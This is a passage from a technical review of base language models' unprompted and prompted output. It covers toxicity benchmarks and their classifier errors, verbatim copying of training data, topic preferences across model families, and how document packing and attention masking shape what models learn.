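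The clearest comparison is between the two sets of text from CTRL, a model whose training documents each began with a code naming their source. Gehman and colleagues started one set with the code for web links and the other with the code for Wikipedia, and the Wikipedia set had clearly lower expected maximum toxicity than any other. They describe this as the effect of training on Wikipedia. Because both sets came from the same weights, it is better evidence that one model can produce several kinds of document with different rates of toxicity and switch between them on a cue, as the mixture account says.

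All of these results depend on Perspective, whose labels matched the researchers' own on 88% of 100 web documents but on only 80% of 100 GPT-2 passages. Expected maximum toxicity is especially sensitive to Perspective's errors, because one false alarm can raise the maximum for a whole set.

### Copied text, checked against the whole corpus

Copying is easier to measure than toxicity because it doesn't require a classifier. Barmina and colleagues searched each model's entire training corpus for passages that matched its output word for word. They tested three base models. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained on another 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them from a Danish corpus called Dynaword. The third model, OLMo 3, has 32 billion parameters.

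Each model received five kinds of input:

- the start marker alone
- the start marker and one common word
- an everyday sentence
- a sentence similar to the training data but from a source outside it, such as a Wikipedia article created later
- the first 50 tokens of a real training document

The last of these is a standard attack for extracting training data and measures capability, while the other four measure propensity. There were 10,000 outputs for each kind of input with each pairing of model and corpus, 200,000 in all. The table gives the percentage of outputs with a copied span of at least 50 tokens, excluding spans that only repeat one phrase.

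| Model and corpus searched | No prompt | One common word | Everyday sentence | Similar sentence | Real document opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3, its pretraining corpus | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

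Matches this long are unlikely to be coincidences. When the researchers ran the same search on their own prompt sentences, none of which appears in full in the corpora, the longest match was 49 tokens and the average was about seven.

To compare propensity with capability, they divide the rate in a non-adversarial setting, *f<sub>p</sub>*, by the sum of that rate and the rate under attack, *f<sub>c</sub>*:

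$$PM = \frac{f_p}{f_p + f_c}$$

A score of 0.5 means the model copies equally often in both settings. For OLMo 3, the score is 41.4/(41.4 + 9.0) = 0.82 with no prompt and 0.8/(0.8 + 9.0), or about 0.08, with everyday sentences. Because the score is a ratio, models with similar scores can copy at different rates. For unprompted copying, DFM Decoder scores 0.52 on Dynaword and Comma scores 0.57 on the Common Pile, but DFM Decoder copies in 11.0% of outputs and Comma in 17.7%.

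Models copy more text with no prompt than under an attack designed to make them copy it. The attack starts from randomly chosen documents, few of which the model has memorised. Only 1.0% to 2.2% of the attack's outputs correctly continued the source document for the next 50 tokens, so most of the copied spans came from other documents. With no prompt, the model starts wherever its probabilities are highest, which is often at the beginning of a text it has memorised.

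### Licences, exercises and old newspaper notices

Most of the long unprompted copies are boilerplate. Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 matched outputs for each model, corpus and setting. A language model sorted the outputs, and the researchers checked the result. OLMo 3's unprompted copies were mostly coding exercises and other code (72 of 100). About half of Comma's were code and about half contained licence or copyright notices, with some overlap. The rest included publishers' front matter and wiki maintenance pages. DFM Decoder copied formulaic notices of sales, rentals and auctions from the 18th- and 19th-century newspapers in Dynaword. The sample favoured the longest matches, so these proportions don't describe everything the models wrote.

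Long copied spans appear in 41.4% of OLMo 3's unprompted outputs, mainly because it writes code so often. A simple rule classified 82% of the outputs as code-like. Only 8.7% of the other 18% had a long copied span, so code-like outputs account for about 40 of the 41.4 percentage points.

The same rule allows a rough test of the mixture account, which in its simplest form predicts that a model's unprompted outputs are code-like about as often as its training documents are. When OLMo 3 continued the openings of random training documents, 16% of its outputs were code-like, which suggests that roughly 16% of the documents are too. Its unprompted share was five times as high. Comma produced code-like text less often unprompted (29%) than when it continued real documents (47%). The prediction was therefore badly wrong for both models.

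The sampling may be partly responsible, since Barmina and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which favours common openings over rarer ones. Suppose that 16% of documents are code and all begin with the same token, while the other 84% are divided evenly among 8,400 different first tokens. Temperature 0.7 alone would raise the share of code to 82%. This is an extreme case because real code is never so uniform, but it shows that the samples can't separate a miscalibrated model from the effect of temperature. Sampling at temperature 1 with no top-p cut would make it possible to tell them apart.

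Adding one common word, such as "The", after the start marker cut the code-like share of OLMo 3's outputs from 82% to 11% and long copies from 41.4% to 8.6%. Everyday sentences reduced the copying further, to below 1%. Both habits therefore depend largely on the absence of a prompt. The odds of code fell from about 4.6 to 0.12 with the one-word prompts, so under the mixture account these words must be nearly 40 times less likely at the start of code than at the start of other text, which is quite plausible.

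### What duplication explains

Models memorise repeated text more readily, and duplication does explain which documents the attack can extract. Comma correctly reproduced the second half of a 100-token passage in 0.9% of attempts when the passage occurred once in its corpus, and in 49% when it occurred ten times or more, although the second figure comes from only 26 passages. The long spans that models copied were also usually common. In Comma's unprompted output, the first 50 tokens of the median copied span occurred 25 times in the corpus.

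Duplication doesn't explain why models copy as much with no prompt as under the attack. In 6.6% of unprompted outputs and 5.1% of outputs under attack, Comma copied spans whose first 50 tokens occur only once in the corpus. DFM Decoder's rates for Dynaword were 4.6% and 3.8%. This measure is of little use for OLMo 3, because its corpus often has near-identical documents side by side, and few of the spans it copied occur only once.

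Text that occurs once in a corpus may still appear several times in training. Comma was trained on 2 trillion tokens from a corpus of 464 billion, an average of more than four passes. Counting copies in the corpus therefore understates how often a passage appeared in training, and the size of the undercount varies by source when developers repeat some sources more than others.

### A little Danish at the end of training

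DFM Decoder is the clearest test of whether a model's unprompted writing reflects its whole corpus or the last phase of training. According to Barmina and colleagues, it mostly writes Danish, which makes up 67% of the tokens in the last phase but only about 1% of all the tokens it trained on. If the total share determined what the model writes, about one sample in a hundred would be in Danish.

No count of outputs by language is given, but the models' copying rates allow an estimate. With no prompt, Comma copied long spans from the Common Pile in 17.7% of outputs and DFM Decoder in 1.9%. If DFM Decoder's English outputs contained copies as often as Comma's, about 11% of its outputs were English. DFM Decoder may copy less even in English, since its rate with an English cue word was 60% of Comma's. Correcting for that raises the English share to about 18%. On either assumption, more than four-fifths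 of DFM Decoder's outputs were Danish.

The data mix in the final training phase predicts this far better than the mix over all of training. If the first token determined the language, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 would raise the 67% to 73%. The remaining gap could come from the difference between counting documents and counting tokens, or from the roughness of this estimate.

The change also happened quickly. The Danish training had three stages of about 10 billion tokens each. Before this training, the longest passage that an unprompted output shared with the Common Pile averaged 36 tokens. After the first stage the average was 10.5, and after the last it was 10.3. The shift was essentially complete by the end of the first stage, when Danish made up about a third of one percent of all the text the model had trained on.

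DFM Decoder retained its English. Given the openings of real English documents, it produced long copies from the Common Pile in 11.4% of outputs, slightly below Comma's 13.6%. The main change was in the language it started in, which the loss function plausibly explains. A model that puts 1% probability on Danish when 67% of documents are Danish incurs about 2.5 nats of extra loss per document from the choice of language alone, and training corrects such a large error fast. Dynaword has 5.7 million documents and the model went through it about three times, so it saw some 17 million Danish openings. Little in this phase of training would have erased the English it already knew, especially since a third of the tokens still came from the Common Pile.

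Predicting DFM Decoder's unprompted output from an audit of all its training data would have put Danish at 1%, which is too low by a factor of more than 80. If the same holds for other properties, the toxic share of the data a model trained on last matters more than the toxic share of the whole corpus. The effect may be weaker for toxicity, because the first few words set a document's language while abuse can begin anywhere, and DFM Decoder is a single case.

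It also raises the possibility that OLMo 3's tendency to write coding exercises comes from midtraining. The results don't settle this. Barmina and colleagues searched about 6 trillion tokens of what they call pretraining data, and they don't discuss midtraining. The copied exercises appear in the data they searched, so the model may have been trained on them before midtraining. But midtraining on many similar exercises could still have made them its most likely opening. Sampling the model just before and just after midtraining would show whether the tendency arose then.

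### Topics after a neutral opening

Few developers publish their training data, so researchers can usually see only the output. Kwon and Zou used their 36 topic-neutral openings to collect 16,000 samples from each of 16 models in four families, or 256,000 in total. Each sample could run to 4,096 tokens. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled the subject of each one.

The mix of subjects differed considerably between families. More than half of the text from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, was about programming (27.1%) or mathematics (24.6%). Together, those two subjects made up 22.7% of the text from Qwen and 19.9% from DeepSeek, both from Chinese companies, and even less from Meta's Llama. Llama wrote most often about literature (9.1%), and also wrote a good deal about psychology and philosophy. DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of samples, compared with less than 0.05%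 for GPT-OSS. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions with answer options.

The models' texts also differed in difficulty. A second language model rated 68% of GPT-OSS's programming texts as advanced or expert, compared with 28% of Llama's. Many of GPT-OSS's were competition-style programming problems.

GPT-OSS-120B was one of the models studied and also the judge that labelled the samples by subject, which could have biased the labels. Kwon and Zou therefore had two models from other companies relabel about 33,000 samples. All three judges chose the same subject for 63% of these samples, and the main differences between model families remained. Disagreements were mostly between related subjects, such as medicine and biology.

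Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen writes exam questions because its training included many of them. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure it and had no corpus to search. All 16 models were also post-trained, and leaving out the chat formatting doesn't undo that training.

Some of the output looks like a product of post-training. About 7% of samples fell into loops, and more than a quarter of the loops from Qwen and GPT-OSS contained polite phrases such as "feel free to" and "let me know". One DeepSeek sample was laid out like a stored chatbot conversation, with a mathematics question labelled as coming from a human and the answer labelled "gpt". Such text could come from web pages containing chatbot transcripts or from post-training data, or the model could have generated it without copying either. GPT-OSS often wrote competition problems, which may also come from post-training,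 since developers often use problems with checkable answers at that stage.

The style of the prompt also affected the topics. Openings like "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology, while conversational openings, step-by-step ones and bare punctuation led to more mathematics and programming. When Kwon and Zou randomly split the openings within each style into two halves, both halves gave similar results, so the differences between model families don't depend on a few odd prompts. The percentages still depend on the mix of styles. GPT-OSS's 27.1%, for example, is specific to these 36 openings, and another equally neutral set might well give a different figure.

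A model's preferences also don't show what it can do. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of samples, but Kwon and Zou point out that it isn't necessarily worse than the other models on legal benchmarks. A model can know a subject or language but almost never start with it, as with DFM Decoder and English.

### Models with identical training data

In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) tested whether models trained on the same data can be told apart by their output, which would show that the data alone doesn't determine it. They trained classifiers to guess which model had written a text. Each text was prompted with the first 50 characters of a web page, but was sampled from the model's full, unadjusted probabilities.

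The first test used six public base models of about 7 billion parameters, each with its own training data. The better of two classifiers correctly identified the model 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Some clues clearly reflected how developers had prepared their training data. For example, headings in a web formatting language pointed to Mistral, and the string "XXXX", which often replaces personal details, pointed to a Japanese company's model.

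Suzuki and colleagues trained three models of different sizes on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text. A classifier correctly identified which model had written a text 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. When the three models were the same size and differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data, it was right 46.1% of the time. Suzuki and colleagues call the traces that distinguish the models' text "natural fingerprints".

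Because the tests have different numbers of models, the percentages are easier to compare after correcting for guessing. An accuracy of 85.0% among six models is what a classifier would score if it recognised 82% of texts with certainty and guessed the rest. The equivalent of that 82% is 33% for the three sizes and 19% for the three seeds. Models trained on identical data were much harder to tell apart, but the public models also differed in design and training settings, so the 82% can't be attributed to the data alone.

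Much of the difference between models trained with different random seeds is in how often they use particular words. A classifier given only word frequencies did almost as well (44.5%) as one given the text in order. The order of the training data affected these frequencies more than the initial weights did. This fits with the Danish case, since in both the effect of a text depends on when it appears in training as well as how often. When Suzuki and colleagues continued training to a trillion tokens, models that differed only in data order or only in initial weights became steadily harder to distinguish.

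Slight differences in word frequencies would hardly affect a prediction of how often a model writes about religion, but small differences can be proportionally large for rare behaviour. Gehman and colleagues sampled two sizes of GPT-2, both trained on WebText. At least one passage was toxic in 33% of the smaller model's sets of 25 unprompted passages and 45% of the larger model's. That works out to 1.6% and 2.4% of single passages, so the larger model wrote toxic text about one and a half times as often, though Gehman and colleagues considered the two similarly toxic.

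## Harmful continuations of harmless prompts

People rarely use a language model without giving it some text, so most tests of harmful output supply a prompt. Researchers usually take the first part of a real sentence or passage from the web, have the model finish it, and score the result. They can also compare the model's ending with the human author's.

### Half a sentence from the web

For RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to score sentences from OpenWebText for toxicity and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale from 0 to 1. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more on their own and count as toxic, while the other 77,000 count as non-toxic. Each model then wrote 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens for each prompt.

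Each of the five models (counting CTRL with its web code and with its Wikipedia code as two) wrote something toxic at least once for roughly half of the non-toxic prompts, ranging from 44% for CTRL with the Wikipedia code to 60% for GPT-1. For toxic prompts, the range was 82% to 90%. The models date from 2018 to 2020, so the figures are out of date, but researchers still use the prompts.

A single continuation was much less likely to be toxic. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's 48% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries would mean that 2.6% of its continuations were toxic. The average must be higher if some prompts are riskier than others, because a prompt that produces ten toxic continuations counts only once. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, drew one continuation per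 prompt from the smallest GPT-2 and found that 4.2% were toxic. They call their prompts non-toxic but chose them by position in the dataset, so some toxic prompts may have raised the figure.

Even the non-toxic prompts are not a fair sample of harmless text. Half of the original sentences were toxic as a whole, but only 22% of the prompts were. More than a third of the non-toxic prompts must therefore come from toxic sentences, most of which presumably became toxic in the second half. GPT-2's continuations were less toxic than the original endings, but this comparison is unfair too, because the sampling favoured sentences with toxic endings.

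Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts that led each of the five models to write at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more for toxicity. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. Those that looked harmless tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase, such as "full of". An opening quotation mark signals speech, which is presumably ruder than the prose around it.

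### Corpus and context

With its Wikipedia control code and no prompt, CTRL wrote text that was much less toxic than any other model's. It lost most of that advantage with non-toxic prompts. Its expected maximum toxicity was then 0.49, compared with 0.52 for CTRL with its web code and 0.51 for GPT-2. Gehman and colleagues concluded that context can strongly influence toxicity whatever the source of the training data.

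The two versions of CTRL share the same weights, so only the cue differed. Under the mixture account, the control code is evidence that the document is an encyclopedia article, while half a sentence from a page shared on Reddit is evidence against that. The result shows that a dozen tokens can outweigh a source label. A model trained only on Wikipedia might have behaved quite differently.

The two copies of GPT-2 with extra training are a better test, because their data did differ. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. For text generated without a prompt, it gives the share of 25-passage sets with at least one toxic passage.

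| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-2, further trained on the least toxic documents | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| GPT-2, further trained on the most toxic documents | 93% | 77% | 96% |

Both the training data and the prompt affected the rate. With non-toxic prompts, it ranged from 23% to 77% depending on the extra training data. For the original GPT-2, it was 48% with non-toxic prompts and 88% with toxic ones. Non-toxic prompts also raised the rate for two of the models and lowered it for the third. This would be expected if a prompt is evidence about the kind of document it comes from. For a model whose recent training text was nearly all toxic, a harmless half-sentence is a sign that the document differs from most of that text.

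### HAVOC

Mendu and colleagues built HAVOC from the web pages in their audit. It uses longer passages than RealToxicityPrompts and covers their five kinds of harm. They had a language model extract 10,376 passages related to a known harm, then choose where to cut each one to make a harmful continuation as likely as possible.

Six base models continued the passages: three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, two of Meta's Llama 3.2, and Mistral 7B. Each wrote 200 tokens by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. GPT-4 Omni, using the labelling prompt from the audit, then labelled each opening both alone and together with its continuation. If the combined text was toxic, it counted as a leak. A leak is neutral if the opening was safe, passive if the opening was either safe or topical (about a harm without promoting it), and provocative if the opening was already toxic.

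| Average leak rate | Neutral | Passive | Provocative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 1.0% | 7.3% | 64.8% |
| Ideological harm | 1.8% | 13.7% | 60.5% |
| Sexual | 1.4% | 10.7% | 79.9% |
| Illegal activities | 2.0% | 10.5% | 73.8% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 2.5% | 14.8% | 72.0% |
| Any harm | 9.6% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

One passive leak began with a topical passage saying that until recently only manufacturers had studied microwave ovens, and that they had an interest in telling a positive story. A Gemma model added, "They are not interested in examining its negative effects on food and health." This continuation was labeled toxic, presumably for misinformation. A leak rate counts it the same as a slur, although the two are very different.

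Mendu and colleagues also give an overall leak rate of about 27%, but it is a poor measure of leaks from harmless prompts because it includes toxic openings. Since the leak rate was 12.3% for harmless openings and 76.2% for toxic ones, about 23% of the openings must have been toxic, and these must have produced nearly two-thirds of the leaks.

The 9.6% rate doesn't show how often these models turn harmful on ordinary text, because HAVOC's passages come from pages with a known harm, while over 90% of the pages in the Common Crawl sample are safe. Cutting the passages raises the risk further, since a safe opening in HAVOC often comes just before something harmful. The most useful comparison would be with the original text. If the next sentences there were toxic after half of the safe openings, a model that leaked 9.6% of the time would be far milder than its sources. Mendu and colleagues don't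 give that figure. Greedy decoding also distorts the rate, because it gives only one continuation per opening. A model with a 30% chance of turning harmful at temperature 1 might do so always or never when decoding picks the most likely token at each step.

The leak rates were similar across the models, although three companies had trained them on different corpora. Mendu and colleagues take this as a sign that less toxic training data could improve the models. That may be true, but the similar rates don't show it. The corpora may overlap heavily, as web corpora often do, or contain about the same share of harmful text.

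A strong prompt can also hide a real difference between corpora. Suppose 2% of one corpus is toxic and 4% of another. An opening that is five times as likely in toxic documents as in others gives a toxic continuation 9% of the time with the first corpus and 17% with the second. If the opening is 150 times as likely in toxic documents, the rates are 75% and 86%. Doubling the toxic share therefore nearly doubles the rate for mild openings but raises it by only about a seventh for provocative ones. Similar rates for neutral prompts would be much better evidence of similar corpora than similar rates for provocative prompts, but the table only gives averages over all six models, so it doesn't show how much the neutral rates varied.

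### Newer base models on harmless prompts

Recent figures for harmless prompts are scarce, partly because researchers now test models on harder prompts. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), for example, uses only the "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, on the grounds that toxicity on the rest is already low.

Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, tested harmless prompts from the DecodingTrust benchmark. The "toxicity probability" was 20.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 20.9% for Gemma 7B and 21.7% for Mistral 7B. Bloom 7B, a multilingual model from the BigScience collaboration, scored 10.3%. For toxic prompts, all four scored between 95% and 100%. Post-training lowered the scores on harmless prompts to 2.6% for the assistant version of Llama and 4.7% for that of Mistral.

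These percentages are probably the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, as in the older work. Zhang and colleagues define toxicity probability as an average toxicity score, but Gemma's 98% on toxic prompts is higher than its expected maximum toxicity of 0.84, and an average can't exceed the expected maximum. They don't report in their methods section how many continuations they drew, so we can't calculate the chance that a single one is toxic. Comparisons within the study are safer. Three base models from three companies scored within 1.5 points of each other, while Bloom scored half as high. Bloom's different corpus may explain the gap, but so may its other differences from those models.

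Mendu and colleagues ran the same six models on RealToxicityPrompts as on HAVOC, with the same settings, and found a leak rate of roughly 6%, about half the passive leak rate on HAVOC. They used a different judge from Gehman and colleagues and one greedy continuation of 200 tokens, which is ten times the length Gehman and colleagues allowed. All of these are small open models from 2024 or earlier, so their rates may not hold for the base models behind the leading systems of late 2026.

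### Errors in the scores

Perspective's scores matched the judgements of Gehman and colleagues less often on GPT-2's text than on web text, though with only 100 texts of each kind the gap could be due to chance. The correlation between the scores and their judgements also fell, from 0.83 on web text to 0.65 on GPT-2's text, and this drop is less likely to be due to chance. Machine text may be harder to score because it is less coherent and because Perspective was trained on comments that people wrote.

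Gehman and colleagues treat a Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, points out that its makers adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. The scores can therefore greatly overstate the probability when toxic text is rare. Even if a score of 0.9 were exactly right for such a dataset, only about 16% of texts with that score would be toxic in a collection where 2% of all texts are. The review also notes that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text. A 200-token continuation is perhaps 800 characters long, so abuse that starts late goes unscored unless researchers split the text.

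Perspective's scores also change over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective in February 2023, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The score for a line introducing Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 in 2020 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. About 230 prompts moved the other way, and those whose scores rose most mostly contained obscenities that the older version had missed.

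Rescoring also changed the rank of 24 of the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored their stored outputs. One model from OpenAI rose from 35th to 23rd. Zhang's 20% for Llama and GPT-2's 48% come from different versions of the classifier, so they can't be compared as evidence of progress. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day, after which nobody will be able to rescore text with it. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which will help with old datasets but not with new output.

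Language models are the obvious replacement, but they also make mistakes. If HAVOC's judge erred on safe openings as often as in its hand-labelled test (79% recall and about 6% false alarms), the true neutral leak rate would be about 5% instead of 9.6%. With the same recall and no false alarms, it would be 12%. The judge also labels the opening and continuation together, so it may attribute something in the opening to the model. In one published example, the opening contains the claim that microwaves damage DNA, the continuation shifts to a stereotype about the reserved manners of European women, and the label changes from topical to toxic. It is hard to tell whether the stereotype or the microwave claim caused the change.

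*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six LLM judges gave the same verdict on an answer after it was translated into five other languages. The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether answers about violence and similar harms were safe, four judges scored between 0.75 and 0.80, and the other two scored 0.37 and 0.50. On advice in fields such as finance, no judge with a meaningful score exceeded 0.58. The answers came from an assistant, so the scores may differ for base-model text, but overt abuse is probably easier to judge than advice there too.

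The judge that scored 0.37 gave matching verdicts 95% of the time. It called nearly everything safe, so most of that agreement would have occurred by chance. The same problem arises in judging base models' continuations of harmless prompts, because most of them are harmless. If two judges each flag 3% of texts but never the same ones, they still agree on 94%.

### Filtering and scoring with the same classifier

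A classifier's mistakes are hardest to notice when researchers use it both to clean the training data and to score the model. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective both to pick their least toxic documents and to measure the improvement. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on reducing toxicity, openly does the same for one of its comparison models, using the classifier Detoxify to filter the training data and score the outputs, and calls this a "best-case comparison".

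Suppose 1% of a corpus is open insults and another 1% is coded ones, and the classifier finds 80% of the open insults but only 10% of the coded ones. Filtering then removes 0.9% of the corpus and leaves about 1.1% that is still abusive. The classifier would give the filtered corpus a perfect score and a model that reproduced it an almost perfect one, although the model's real rate of abuse had fallen by less than half. False alarms also distort the score. Perspective flags harmless African American English too often, so a model trained on less of it writes less of it and gets a better toxicity score without being any less abusive.

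A second classifier is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Detoxify is a poor check on Perspective because it was trained on data that Perspective's makers released for public competitions. Human readers are a better check if they also read outputs the classifier labeled non-toxic.

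## Experiments on document structure

Developers train models on sequences of fixed length, which may hold several documents or only part of one. Two models can therefore train on the same pages and learn different things, depending on where the pages are split, which pages are next to each other and which words the pages begin with. The mixture account treats a corpus as a set of separate documents and predicts behaviour from how many there are of each kind. Those counts would be the same for both models, so the account cannot explain the difference.

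### Packing two documents into one sequence

Training is most efficient on sequences of equal length, but documents range from a few words to whole books. Developers therefore join and cut documents to fit, which is called packing. They usually join documents end to end in random order, with an end marker after each one, and cut the result at a fixed length, such as 2,048 or 8,192 tokens.

Suppose each training sequence is 12 tokens long and every word is one token. The first document is "Simmer the soup for ten minutes" and the second is "The striker missed a late penalty and left the pitch". The first training sequence contains the whole first document, the marker between documents, and "The striker missed a late". The second sequence starts with "penalty and left the pitch" and continues with a third document.

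Both the join and the cut could teach a model to drift. At the join, the subject changes from soup to football, and nothing in the earlier text explains the change. A model that learns the pattern properly will change subject only after writing an end-of-document marker, where software normally stops generating. If the software carries on, the reader sees a recipe turn into a match report. A model that learns the pattern badly might sometimes change subject in the middle of a document.

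No marker shows where a document was cut. In the second sequence, the model has to predict "left the pitch" from text that doesn't mention the striker, so training rewards it for writing about things that haven't been introduced.

Cuts are common when sequences are short. A page of 1,200 tokens has about a 59% chance of being cut at a sequence length of 2,048, but only 15% at 8,192. Documents longer than the sequence length are always cut. In *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, Freeburg (2026) calculates that *Moby-Dick* becomes 35 fragments at a length of 8,192, at most one of which starts at the beginning of the book.

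### Cutting fewer documents

In *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a packing method that cuts only documents longer than a training sequence. It then fits the pieces and the uncut documents together into sequences without further cuts. With documents of 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens and a sequence length of 8, the usual method cuts three documents, while this one cuts only the longest. It needs hardly any extra sequences, because short documents fill the gaps.

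The models in each pair differed only in packing. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, and the 7-billion-parameter models were trained on 300 billion tokens of code. The table gives results for sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| Measure | Usual packing | Fewer cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when a passage contradicts what the model knows | 45.6% | 51.0% |
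| Correct answers when an instruction conflicts with a memorised text | 35.6% | 41.6% |
| Programs that use an undefined name, first test | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| Programs that use an undefined name, second test | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| Sentences in a news summary, when the prompt asks for three | 4.9 | 3.1 |

The undefined names are the clearest case of document structure reappearing in output. A cut can separate the line that defines a name from the lines that use it, so the training data contain programs with undefined names, and the model writes such programs too. At a sequence length of 8,192, the gains in the first two rows shrink to about three percentage points each, as expected if cuts are the cause, since longer sequences cut fewer documents.

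Ding and colleagues also use a toy model to show why a missing opening matters. The first token of a sequence is a fair coin toss, and each later token copies it with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.9, a model trained on whole sequences and shown only the first token predicts a match for the next token with 90% probability. A model trained on sequences without their first token learns only how often later tokens match one another, which is 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). It therefore predicts a match with 82% probability even when shown the first token, so it relies too little on the opening. A language model with the same fault would produce text that is less consistent with its prompt.

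### Attention between neighbours

Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Ordinarily it reaches back to the start of the training sequence, across any markers. Masking confines it to the current document. In the example, the model's task at the word "missed" changes from the first of these to the second:

$$p(\text{missed} \mid \text{Simmer, the, soup, \ldots, marker, The, striker}) \quad \text{and} \quad p(\text{missed} \mid \text{The, striker})$$

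Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with and without masking on the same 150 billion tokens. At a sequence length of 8,192, masking lowered the average perplexity on unseen documents from 9.07 to 8.08 and raised accuracy at classifying texts from examples in the prompt from 62% to 71%. The perplexity test presented each document alone, as in the masked model's training, so part of the perplexity improvement may only reflect that match.

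They also placed an unrelated document of 256 tokens, followed by a marker, in front of another document. At the 256th token of the second document, models trained without masking still gave 45% to 52% of their attention to the unrelated one. Each document made up half of the visible text at that point, so the models were dividing their attention roughly as if the marker weren't there. Some of this attention may matter little, because attention heads, the units that draw information from earlier tokens, often put spare attention on the first token of a sequence, where it has little effect on the prediction. Here that token belonged to the unrelated document.

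Some attention heads learn to separate documents. *First Passage Attention* (2026), which introduces a new attention design, describes one that learned to discard the previous document at its end marker. The developers picked their examples by inspection, so this is evidence that a model can learn the rule, but not that whole models follow it.

Masking has since become common. *KORMo* (2025) describes an open Korean model whose developers adopted it after a test in which the average task score was 44.5% with masking and 43.4% without. A model trained with masking throughout never had access to neighbouring documents, so it can't have learned from them to change subject. If such models drift as often as others, neighbouring documents aren't the cause.

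The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes masking, and adds that the developers leave the first token of each new document out of the loss. As described, this training never trains the model to predict a document's first token, which is the first prediction it has to make when it starts from a marker alone. The mixture account therefore does not explain the first word such a model writes.

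### Neighbours that belong together

Attention across documents can help when the documents are related. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) further trained small assistant models on Wikipedia articles, then trained them to answer questions by recalling several articles from memory. Each training sequence held either one article or a few from the reading list for the same question.

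A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered 57% of one set of questions correctly when trained with one article per sequence, 68% with six and 63% with ten. When it recalled an article's title correctly, it got the contents wrong 31% of the time with one article per sequence, 14% with two and 44% with ten. A few articles per sequence therefore worked better than one or ten. The improvement over single articles depended on attention between articles.

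In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) varied the arrangement of synthetic text. They had a language model rephrase each of 164,000 web pages up to 32 times, then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the originals and the rephrasings. With the rephrasings shuffled, the model did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real data. Joining all the versions of a page into one long "megadoc" raised the figure to 1.64. Another kind of megadoc, made by inserting generated explanations into the original page, raised it to 1.80.

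Comparing 1.48 with 1.64 comes close to isolating the effect of document structure, since both models trained on the same kind of rephrasings, arranged differently. But Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each arrangement, and the megadocs did best with longer training.

None of these experiments on packing counted off-topic text. Kim and colleagues measured loss and benchmark scores, *KORMo* gives task scores, and Zhao and colleagues measured perplexity, task scores and attention. Prato and colleagues scored answers and recalled articles. Ding and colleagues came closest with the summaries that ran past three sentences, but a summary can be too long without leaving its subject. The idea that packing causes drift is therefore plausible but untested. A direct test would train two base models that differ only in masking, sample from both, and count how often each changes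 subject before it writes an end marker.

### Repetition in the data and loops in the output

For loops, by contrast, researchers have altered training and then measured the text that models write. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) score a text by the share of its word pairs that repeat earlier ones:

$$\text{rep-2} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different word pairs}}{\text{number of word pairs}}$$

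"The cat sat and the cat slept" has six pairs, of which five are different, so it scores 1/6, or 17%.

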